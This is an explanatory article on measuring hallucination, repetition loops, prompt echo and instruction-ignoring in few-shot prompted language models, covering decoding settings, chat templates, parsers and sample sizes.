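# Hallucination, repetition and ignored instructions in few-shot prompted language models, and how to measure them

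## Few-shot prompting and the three kinds of failure

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a language model a prompt containing a few solved examples of a task, followed by one unsolved case. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. People use few-shot prompting for translation, summarising, classification and many other tasks, and mostly judge it by accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches a reference answer. Accuracy does not distinguish between kinds of failure. The model may add content that nothing supports, which is what most people mean by hallucination. It may repeat itself, or it may ignore the instruction, sometimes by returning the prompt itself.

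The term took its present sense from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model several solved examples, or demonstrations, followed by one input to complete. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the model's input could hold. A prompt with one demonstration is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot". The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change in any of these settings, but the demonstrations still help. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

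Here is a small few-shot prompt with invented notes. It has an instruction, two demonstrations and a new case.

> Summarise the note in one sentence.
>
> Note: The pool in Leeds closes on 3 May so that builders can repair the roof. It reopens on 10 May.
> Summary: The Leeds pool closes from 3 to 10 May for roof repairs.
>
> Note: The library in Cork has bought 400 children's books. Readers can borrow them from Monday.
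> Summary: Cork's library will lend 400 new children's books from Monday.
>
> Note: The ferry from Dover to Calais did not sail on Tuesday morning because of high winds. It sailed again at 14:00.
> Summary:

The note about the ferry is the source, the text on which the output should rest.

### How the model continues the prompt

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. The cycle ends when the rule picks an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes the process as a tree in which each node is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token,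 and each finished output is a path from the prompt to an end marker. Ordinary decoding never goes back up the tree, so a poor early pick stays in the text and affects every later probability.

Suppose the output so far is "High winds stopped the", and only four tokens could come next. (In reality there are tens of thousands, most very improbable.) The table shows invented probabilities for the four and how common settings change them, with all figures rounded.

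| Next token | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 50% | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| Dover | 30% | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| boat | 15% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| train | 5% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "ferry", so in principle it gives the same output every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities to pieces of a line and sampling to throwing a dart at it. In this comparison, greedy decoding always takes the longest piece.

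Temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) notes that this becomes greedy decoding as T approaches zero. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p and rescales their probabilities. With p at 0.9, the first three tokens stay and "train" drops out. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities.

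"Train" matters because it would start a summary about something the note never mentions. The chance of that is 12% at temperature 2 and below 1% at 0.5. But the most cautious setting is not necessarily the best. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that favoring highly probable text can lead to repetition. In one example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, continued a made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution avoided the loop but produced incoherent text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

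Repetition penalties counter loops directly by lowering the score of every token that has already appeared in the output, before the model's raw scores become probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that divides positive scores by a factor, typically 1.1 to 1.3, and multiplies negative scores by the same factor. With a factor of 1.25, a score of 2 falls to 1.6 and a score of −2 falls to −2.5. Two simpler variants subtract an amount from the score. A frequency penalty grows with each earlier use of the token, while a presence penalty stays the same however often the token has appeared. All of these penalties can also discourage repetition that the text needs, since a summary may need the word "ferry" twice. They matter less than they used to. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent frontier chat models largely do without one, even under greedy decoding.

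### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it treats the line "Summarise the note in one sentence" as text to continue. It produces a summary mostly because the demonstrations in the prompt pair notes with summaries. An instruction-tuned model is a base model further trained to carry out requests, so the instruction itself steers it towards a summary, and the demonstrations mainly determine length, style and format.

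The difference is clearest without demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human-written answers and human rankings of outputs. The researchers asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT began the story, while GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, a sensible continuation if the prompt came from a list of writing exercises. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. Demonstrations narrowed the gap, but human raters still preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of a same-sized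 GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt in 71% of comparisons.

Newer models show the same broad pattern. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each prompted with 32 demonstrations. The instruction-tuned versions scored higher in all three families and followed the task and the required output format more closely.

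Demonstrations do not reliably help either type of model, though. Of the 20 instruction-tuned models in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), 12 gave a larger share of acceptable outputs with three examples than with none. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested five base models on two benchmarks. Scores rose with examples in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five, although the paper concludes that examples help. Llama-3B rose from 57% to 74% on school mathematics but fell from 62% to 46% on medical calculations. Somebody has to read the outputs to tell whether the lower score came from calculating badly, copying an example or writing something that the scoring program could not read.

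### One task, five outputs

Five invented outputs for the ferry prompt show what there is to find.

| Output | Label |
|---|---|
| High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry on Tuesday morning, and it sailed again at 14:00. | Correct |
| High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry on Tuesday morning and left 300 passengers waiting in the terminal. | Unsupported content |
| High winds stopped the ferry on Tuesday morning. High winds stopped the ferry on Tuesday morning. High winds stopped the ferry on… (and so on to the length limit) | Repetition loop |
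| Summarise the note in one sentence. | Prompt echo |
| Le ferry de Douvres à Calais n'a pas navigué mardi matin en raison de vents violents. Il a repris la mer à 14 h. | Different task |

The French output is a faithful translation of the note, so every statement in it is supported, but it is useless to someone who wanted a one-sentence summary. This is instruction-ignoring, which covers doing a different task and breaking a stated requirement. It also includes prompt echo, where the model repeats the prompt's wording without being told to. If the model had answered with the sentence about Cork's library, that would be demonstration copying, where the model gives the answer to an example instead of answering the new case. Researchers attribute much of this copying to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the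 token that followed it.

The labels can overlap. The loop above repeats a statement that the note supports, but a model can also repeat an invented statement over and over, and that output would count as both hallucination and repetition.

A sixth output is harder to classify. The model writes the correct summary, leaves a blank line and continues: "Note: The bridge in Cardiff opens to cyclists in June. Summary: Cyclists can use Cardiff's bridge from June." This is over-generation, output that continues after the task is complete. It is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, where a new note follows every summary. Whether it counts as a failure depends partly on the evaluator. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023), double line breaks separate the examples, and the evaluation cuts each output at the same mark. That rule would remove the text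 about Cardiff and leave a correct summary. Without the rule, an annotator would also have to assess the invented note and its summary.

Over-generation can also turn into repetition. *When to Stop?* (2024) documents code models that completed the requested function and then added more functions, tests or the same comment over and over, in some cases up to the length limit. Instruction tuning helps models stop. Cheng and colleagues tested three model families on four tasks, sampling 10,000 outputs per model and task with a limit of 4,000 tokens. In all twelve comparisons, the base model reached the limit more often than the instruction-tuned one. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on coding, where 4.3% of the base model's outputs reached the limit and none of the instruction-tuned model's did.

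The problem persists in frontier models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that trigger extremely long outputs and found them for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, though such outputs are rare under ordinary prompts. They score over-generation by length and repetition by how few distinct word sequences an output contains, which distinguishes long, varied outputs from loops.

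### Contradicted, unmentioned or false

The mention of 300 passengers in the second output is one of several types of unsupported content. We can sort these types by how the statement relates to the source and whether it is true.

| Statement in a summary of the ferry note | Relation to the note | True about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry sailed again at 16:00. | Contradicts it | No, if the note is right |
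| 300 passengers waited in the terminal. | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Calais is in Belgium. | Not mentioned | No |
| Calais is in France. | Not mentioned | Yes |

In the last row, the summary's phrase "the French port of Calais" adds a true statement that the note does not support. Whether that is an error depends on what the summary is for. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses a strict definition, under which a summary is hallucinated if it contains any span, meaning any stretch of words, that the document does not support. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it ignores the document, so "French" would be extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such cases "factual hallucinations" and acknowledges that they could improve summaries. A traveller may well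 find the extra word useful. For a clerk who condenses witness statements, an addition from general knowledge is a fault even when it is correct, because the reader can no longer tell what the witness said.

Truth and support can also conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model has to answer from the document and replies "Paris", it is right about the world but contradicts its source, and the paper counts this as hallucination. It does not count an outdated answer that agrees with the model's training data, such as naming Tokyo as the latest host when the training data ended in 2023. The paper treats that as a factual error, which it considers a separate problem with separate remedies.

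Their distinction is principled but hard for outsiders to apply, since few evaluators can search a model's training data. A more workable definition counts a statement as unsupported if the source does not back it or, when there is no source, if it is false. By that definition, "France" is unsupported in a summary of the ferry note, as is "Tokyo" when given in answer to a question that comes with no source.

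### What a hallucination rate counts

Other researchers use "hallucination" far more broadly. Two surveys, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), classify departures from the user's instructions as "faithfulness hallucination". In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) go further and make following the instruction the only criterion. They asked models to classify sentences as "respectful" or "toxic", without demonstrations, and counted any answer that did not follow the instruction as hallucination, including answers that only repeated the instruction.

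The study used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair contained a newly coined word or a new use of an old one. DeepSeek LLM-7b failed to follow the instruction on at least one sentence in 98.82% of pairs. These failures are probably not invented facts, since the task leaves almost no room for them. The paper's link for this model leads to the base version, which has had no training in following instructions, so the model probably received a bare instruction and continued it as text. Some of the failures may contain a usable answer. For its accuracy scores, the study discards everything except the single word "toxic" or "respectful", so it would exclude a reply such as "I would call this toxic" as a parsing failure, an output that the scoring rule cannot read.

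The same paper also reports a hallucination rate of 1.17% for this model. To isolate the effect of the new word, the researchers counted only the pairs in which the model followed the instruction on the first sentence and failed on the second. Few pairs can count if a model fails on nearly every first sentence, so both figures are correct even though they differ by more than 97 percentage points.

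Neither is comparable with the rates reported by Ouyang and colleagues, who defined hallucination as information absent from the input, in tasks such as summarising where the output should contain only information from the input. By that definition, GPT-3 hallucinated in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes more generally that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing their definitions of hallucination.

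Under the source-based definition, one of the five ferry outputs is a hallucination, the one with the 300 passengers. Under the *Hatevolution* definition, the loop, the echo and the translation are hallucinations, because none of them is a one-sentence summary. The output with the passengers is not, because it follows the instruction, so no output counts as a hallucination under both definitions.

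Narrower terms, such as prompt echoing, need the same care. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt echoing as copying the prompt, or a long stretch of it, without any instruction to do so. Its automatic count includes only outputs that begin with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. That rule would miss the output in the ferry example, which any reader would call an echo, because it repeats only six of the prompt's ninety words.

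## Collecting outputs for measurement

The way researchers collect outputs can create failures that have little to do with the model. A wrong chat template can make a model look as if it ignores instructions, and a strict scoring program can mark correct answers as wrong. Saving the exact prompt, the settings and the raw text of every output makes most of these mistakes easy to find afterwards.

### The chat template

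An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer prompts that follow a particular layout, and a chat template is the code that puts the user's messages into that layout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the template adds special tokens to separate the messages and cue the model's answer. Layouts vary a lot, and the five small models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) each use a different one.

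If an evaluator sends such a model the bare ferry prompt, or wraps it in another model's template, the model may continue the text instead of answering, or may never produce its end marker. These failures can look like ignored instructions or over-generation. Adding a chat template can also be a mistake. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model trained on prompts with plain headings for the instruction and the answer. The standard function for applying a chat template gives this model the wrong format by default, and the unfamiliar markers act as noise. An evaluator can quickly check for these errors by printing one complete prompt, including its markers, before the run.

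### Wording and order

The wording of a prompt can lead a model to echo it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines a mathematics prompt that asked for the answer in a box and showed the box with the word "ANSWER" inside. Some models returned the box with "ANSWER" still in it. A program that counts prompt echoes would include these outputs, even though the prompt could almost be read as an instruction to produce them.

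The kind of answer requested also affects how often a model gives a valid one, at least for weaker models. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 zero-shot prompts per task on three models. When labelling a tweet's stance towards a rumour, Falcon-7B gave a valid answer 72% of the time if the prompt asked for a label, but only 17% if it asked for a numerical score for each label. ChatGPT stayed above 99% either way. An evaluator who had tried only the scoring prompt would have concluded that Falcon-7B usually ignores instructions.

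Newer models are less sensitive to wording than many scores suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 wordings. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. But in a human check of 300 questions from six benchmarks, about 27% had answers that were right under some wordings and wrong under others, so it is still worth using more than one wording.

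The order of the demonstrations can also affect the outputs. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) cites earlier work in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. If a classification prompt ends with three examples labelled "Sports", an excess of "Sports" answers may look like demonstration copying when the cause is the order. Shuffling the demonstrations from case to case and recording each order makes it possible to distinguish the two.

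### The number of demonstrations

More examples in a prompt do not always help. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, for example by whether a sentence describes a function of the program or a quality like security. The prompts contained between 0 and 160 examples. On the larger of the two datasets, most models did best with about 5 to 20. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B then declined gradually, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse from the start.

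The pattern also depended on the task. With 12 classes instead of two, the GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. Llama-3.2-3B tended to assign several classes to one requirement. With two classes and more than 20 examples, it either labeled every requirement functional or guessed. An evaluator could easily wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task or ignores the instruction to pick a class.

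The study does not show exactly why performance fell, because prompt length and example relevance changed together. For these curves, the researchers picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with each new case, so a prompt with 160 examples is much longer than one with ten and its examples are less relevant on average.

### Two controls

A zero-shot control uses the same instruction, template and settings without the demonstrations. Any failure that is just as common in this control does not come from the demonstrations. A length-matched control replaces the demonstrations with other text of the same length, to show how much of the difference between the few-shot and zero-shot results comes from the longer prompt.

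Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used both to study what happens inside a model. Twelve open models classified Ukrainian news and court decisions, with few-shot prompts five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. Ovcharov recorded each model's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network, at the point where the model gives its answer. The study measures how far this state moves when demonstrations enter the prompt, then how far it moves when random text of the same length takes their place. The difference is the part due to what the demonstrations say:

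> content shift = shift with demonstrations − shift with random text

For Llama 3.3 70B, the content shift is 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067, so random text alone accounts for 79% of the total shift. For Granite 8B, it is 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523, and random text accounts for only 14%. The total shift did not predict which models gained from demonstrations on the news task (correlation 0.20). The content shift was a better predictor (rank correlation 0.65), but that figure comes from only ten models and drops to 0.50 without Granite.

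Ovcharov also blocked Llama 3.3 70B's attention to the demonstrations when it chose its answer. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the zero-shot accuracy of 58.3%. Ovcharov takes this as proof that the demonstrations harm the model, but with 204 texts, the model gave just seven more correct answers than it did without the block, and two more than it did zero-shot.

This study applies the random-text control to hidden states, but the same design works for counting failures. Suppose a model falls into loops on 2% of zero-shot prompts and 10% of few-shot prompts. If it also loops on 9% of prompts padded with unrelated text, length explains most of the increase, whereas a rate of 2% on the padded prompts would mean the demonstrations are responsible. Random text is an unusual input that could itself cause failures, and Ovcharov suggests adding controls with shuffled demonstrations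 or wrong labels. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) applied a similar idea to models' answers by having models write a meaningless rationale before answering, which kept the distance between the demonstrations and the answer but removed the reasoning.

### Reasoning models, and when demonstrations help

The zero-shot control is especially important for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on one of the first open reasoning models, reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance. It recommends that users describe the problem and state the output format without examples.

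Wang, Liang and colleagues (*From Harm to Help*, 2025) tested whether better examples would solve this. For each question, they retrieved detailed solutions to similar problems from a collection of 114,000. Accuracy still fell for all five reasoning models on both benchmarks. On problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. This happened partly because models copied steps from problems that only looked similar. Removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

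Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, came to the opposite conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 10% of problems from the 2024 competition without examples, 57% with one and 43% with five. But the low zero-shot score probably reflects the setup, and the examples may have repaired that setup more than they improved the reasoning. The researchers used greedy decoding and a plain question-and-answer layout, and the model wrote phrases like "Wait" more than 400 times per problem on average without examples, but fewer than three times with five. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page includes DeepSeek's advice to use a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition.

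Examples help most when they supply something the model lacks, often the output format. In Dwivedi and Soni's test on news articles, one example raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, from 0.53 to 0.86. With eight examples, it fell back to 0.55. Examples can also correct a bias from training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used altered images in which the right count conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Without examples, many right answers had a probability near zero. Adding 16 examples raised those probabilities substantially.

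The examples should also resemble the new case. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), eight examples as complex as the test question helped somewhat, while eight simpler ones brought no significant gain. Even then, the benefit varies by task. Ovcharov's models gained an average of 24 percentage points on news but only 3.4 on court decisions. Models that already do well without examples have less to gain. In *FEWMMBENCH* (2026), Dogan, Kesen and colleagues tested 26 models that handle images and text, and the instruction-tuned ones gained little from examples or got worse.

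### Decoding, stopping and repeated samples

Greedy decoding makes a test easy to repeat, but it can also produce loops that users would rarely see. In *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), sampling at a temperature of 0.6 significantly reduced repetition and raised scores. The paper still used greedy decoding for its main results, partly for reproducibility. Sampling at a high temperature can also lead to unsupported content. The sensible default is the decoding setting people will use, especially since decoding also affects how many errors human annotators mark.

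A stop sequence is a piece of text at which the software ends the output. For the ferry prompt, "Note:" would cut off the invented note about Cardiff, which could otherwise count as over-generation. A badly chosen stop sequence can make a complete answer look incomplete or missing. If the software stops at the first line break, for example, it cuts off everything after an answer's first paragraph and removes any answer that starts with a line break. To measure over-generation, the evaluator should save the full text and apply the cut afterwards.

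If the token limit is low, a model that explains its choice before naming it may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer, and the output then looks like a refusal or a broken format. A low limit also hides any repetition loop that would have started later. Recording whether each output ended at an end marker, a stop sequence or the token limit makes these cases easy to separate.

When outputs are sampled, one output per prompt is too few to show how often that prompt fails. If a model echoes a certain prompt 10% of the time, a single sample has a 90% chance of missing the echo, and six samples still have a 53% chance (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Taking more samples makes an occasional failure look more common if one bad output marks the prompt as failed, and rarer if every output must be bad. Reporting the share of individual outputs that fail avoids this bias.

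### The parser

A parser is a program that extracts the answer from a model's raw output. If it is too strict, it can mark correct answers as wrong or fail to parse them. The effect differs between models, so using the same parser for all of them does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule-based parser could not parse 47% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's outputs on one difficult benchmark, compared with 6% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

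Dwivedi and Soni scored the same outputs with two parsers. Their models sorted 200 news articles into four topics. The original parser could not parse 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's outputs when the prompt had no examples and 76% when it had five. The F1 score with five examples was 0.26. A new parser that looks for a topic name anywhere in the output reduced the unparsed share to 2% and raised the F1 score to 0.79.

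The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's description is inconsistent. The printed code of the original parser would find the answer "World" in the sentence that the paper gives as an example of a failure. That sentence also exceeds the study's 20-token limit. The new parser takes the first topic name it finds, so it would misread "not World but Business" as "World". Misread or truncated answers could therefore explain some of the decline that remains with the new parser, from 0.91 without examples to 0.64 with two.

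Some outputs cannot be parsed because the model failed. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found that most outputs from which its parser could extract nothing were endless repetitions. Leaving such outputs out of the accuracy score can make a model look better than it is. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, but it first checked 500 responses by hand. Its parser extracted an answer from 98.7%, and the rest included contradictory answers and endlessly repeated characters. Checking by hand is the best way to find what a parser misses. A good rule-based parser can be very reliable. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues' parser, which recognises equivalent expressions, gave results about as stable as those of a language model acting as judge.

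### A recount of FLARE

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) show in *FLARE* how much the parser can matter. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to sort 900 texts about elections into six types of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. The zero-shot prompt defined the types and required a label, a colon and a short explanation. The few-shot prompt added two labelled examples per type. A third prompt, which the paper calls in-context, had fuller definitions, guiding questions and one worked example per type.

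The model answered each prompt six times for every text at a temperature of 1, giving 5,400 outputs per prompt. A text counted as a failure if none of its six outputs had a valid label in the required format. The researchers then read the failures and sorted them into seven types.

| Type of failure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Parsing error | 0 | 337 | 0 |
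| Incomplete input | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Misclassification | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| False positive | 0 | 29 | 3 |
| Neutral content misread | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Contradictory explanations | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 476 | 44 |
| Share of 900 texts | 1.4% | 52.9% | 4.9% |

The few-shot prompt failed about 37 times as often as the zero-shot one (the paper's figure of 38 comes from the rounded percentages). But 337 of its 476 failures, or 70.8%, were parsing errors, including answers like "Classification: Conspiracy", which has a valid label after an extra word. According to the paper, the examples in the few-shot prompt contained similar prefixes and extra text, so the model may have copied their format but been scored against the format in the instruction. The in-context prompt also had examples but produced no parsing errors, so examples alone do not explain the errors.

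If a better parser recovered all 337 parsing errors, 476 − 337 = 139 failures would remain. That is 15.4% of the 900 texts, compared with 1.4% for zero-shot, so the few-shot prompt would still fail almost 11 times as often. More than 139 would actually remain, because some parsing errors were answers such as "None" or "Not Applicable", which no parser can turn into one of the six types.

Those answers also raise doubts about the zero-shot result. Some texts were neutral, such as an announcement about research funding, and the prompt had no category for them. For these texts, "None" is a sensible answer and any valid label is wrong. The zero-shot prompt produced a valid label for nearly every text, and each counts as a success even if it is wrong. The paper does not report accuracy, so the few-shot prompt could have given better answers on some of the texts counted as its failures.

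The study covers one model, one subject and one few-shot prompt with the same 12 examples. Different examples might have produced a very different number of parsing errors. Each failure is labelled only with its main problem, so some of the 337 may also contain a wrong classification. One text in the misclassification group was classified correctly in five of six runs, so it should not count as a failure under the paper's rule.

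### How many outputs to collect

A sample may contain no examples of a rare failure by chance. If a model echoes the prompt in 3% of cases, the chance that 100 independent outputs contain no echoes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no echoes in 100 outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. When a sample contains no failures, the highest compatible rate is approximately three divided by the number of outputs.

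| Independent outputs with no failure | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The outputs have to be independent, and repeated samples from one prompt often are not. In FLARE, the same 13 texts got no response in all six runs under every prompt. That makes 78 failed outputs per prompt, all from only 13 texts. One output for each of 100 texts therefore usually gives a better estimate of how common a failure is than ten outputs for each of ten texts.

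Comparing two prompts takes larger samples. An evaluator needs about 770 independent outputs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between echo rates of 1% and 3%. Dwivedi and Soni, who had 200 articles, estimate that they would have needed at least 700 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 in F1 score.

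## Why models repeat themselves and how to count it

A repetition loop sustains itself because a model that has written the same phrase a few times is likely to write it again, and each new copy makes the next more likely.

### How a loop keeps going

Suppose a model is summarizing a clinic note and has written "no fever no fever". Because "no" has already followed "fever", the model gives "no" a higher probability than it otherwise would. Researchers usually attribute this to induction heads. The model then writes "no fever" again, which lengthens the pattern that led to the repetition.

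Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a repeated phrase gives the chance of one more copy. Multiplying the chances for each copy gives the chance that the loop survives for many more. The table shows this calculation for "no fever", treated as two tokens with equal and constant probabilities.

| Probability of each loop token | One more copy | Ten more copies |
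|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

In a real loop the probabilities rise as the model writes, so it moves down the rows of the table. Top-p sampling can make it impossible for the model to leave the loop. With p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 90% becomes the only candidate, and the 12% in the table's first row becomes 100%. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If the software applies temperature before top-p, a low temperature reduces the probability a token needs to lock. At a temperature of 0.7, about 82% is enough.

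To see how quickly this happens, they gave eleven open models sentences repeated up to 200 times. The typical token passed 90% probability after a single repetition. But a model can leave the loop at a single uncertain token, and it took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model, before every token in half of the sentences had passed 90%. In the last ten repetitions, top-p at 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of the passages, while sampling from the full distribution locked none. Because the researchers wrote the repetitions themselves, this measures how hard a loop is to leave, not how often models enter one.

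Loops can persist even when sampling does not exclude any tokens. On 360 requests for structured text such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit 59 times with its recommended settings and 53 times at the same temperature with no sampling truncation.

Whether a model enters a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found where each loop began in a Llama model's outputs, replaced the first two tokens with other probable ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

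### Training data or copying circuits

Researchers attribute looping either to repetition in the training text, which models reproduce, or to circuits in the trained network that copy earlier text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) reviews the evidence for both explanations in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The strongest support for the data explanation is a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The researchers showed that the link was causal by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training.

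Very little repetitive training data may be enough to make a model's loops reinforce themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find their way through simple graphs. In one version, one training example in a thousand only went back and forth between two points. The longer the resulting model had been looping, the more likely it was to turn back again. Without those examples, the probability of turning back stayed roughly level.

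The two explanations are compatible, since a network learns its copying circuits from its training data. Vera Zúñiga cites work in which the amount of repetition in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. It is still unclear how much of models' repetition the data alone explains.

Vera Zúñiga's study compares 17 existing models. Each run starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token, given only the last two tokens. Some runs end on a self-repeating token, such as a line break followed by endless line breaks. The study calls a model a funnel if at least 30% of its 96 runs end on a self-repeating token and at least 30% end on the same token. Eight of the 17 models are funnels.

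Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are transformers of similar size from the same laboratory, both trained on a public text collection called The Pile, but Pythia got stuck in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo in 5%. Larger models in each family fell into the same category as the smaller one. Training text and size therefore do not fully determine how often a model gets stuck.

The comparison cannot identify what does settle it, because the families also differ in details such as the training schedule and the order of the data. It also cannot overturn the result of Li and colleagues' experiment, which changed the training data directly. One pair of Pythia models comes close to such a test, because one of the two was trained on a copy of The Pile with most duplicates removed. Both models are funnels. However, the model trained on the deduplicated copy went through it about one and a half times, which put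 some of the repetition back.

The study is also a poor guide to few-shot prompts. Just nine tokens of preceding text can change a model's category, and in four of six models the effect disappeared once the input included the last 16 tokens. Vera Zúñiga did not check whether funnels repeat themselves more in ordinary output.

### The return of looping in reasoning models

Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that early language models often repeated themselves in loops. Unlikelihood training, an early response, teaches a model to give lower probabilities to tokens it has already produced. Looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models.

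Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, with 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it learned from, looped in 4%. The researchers attribute this gap to imperfect learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would not loop so much more.

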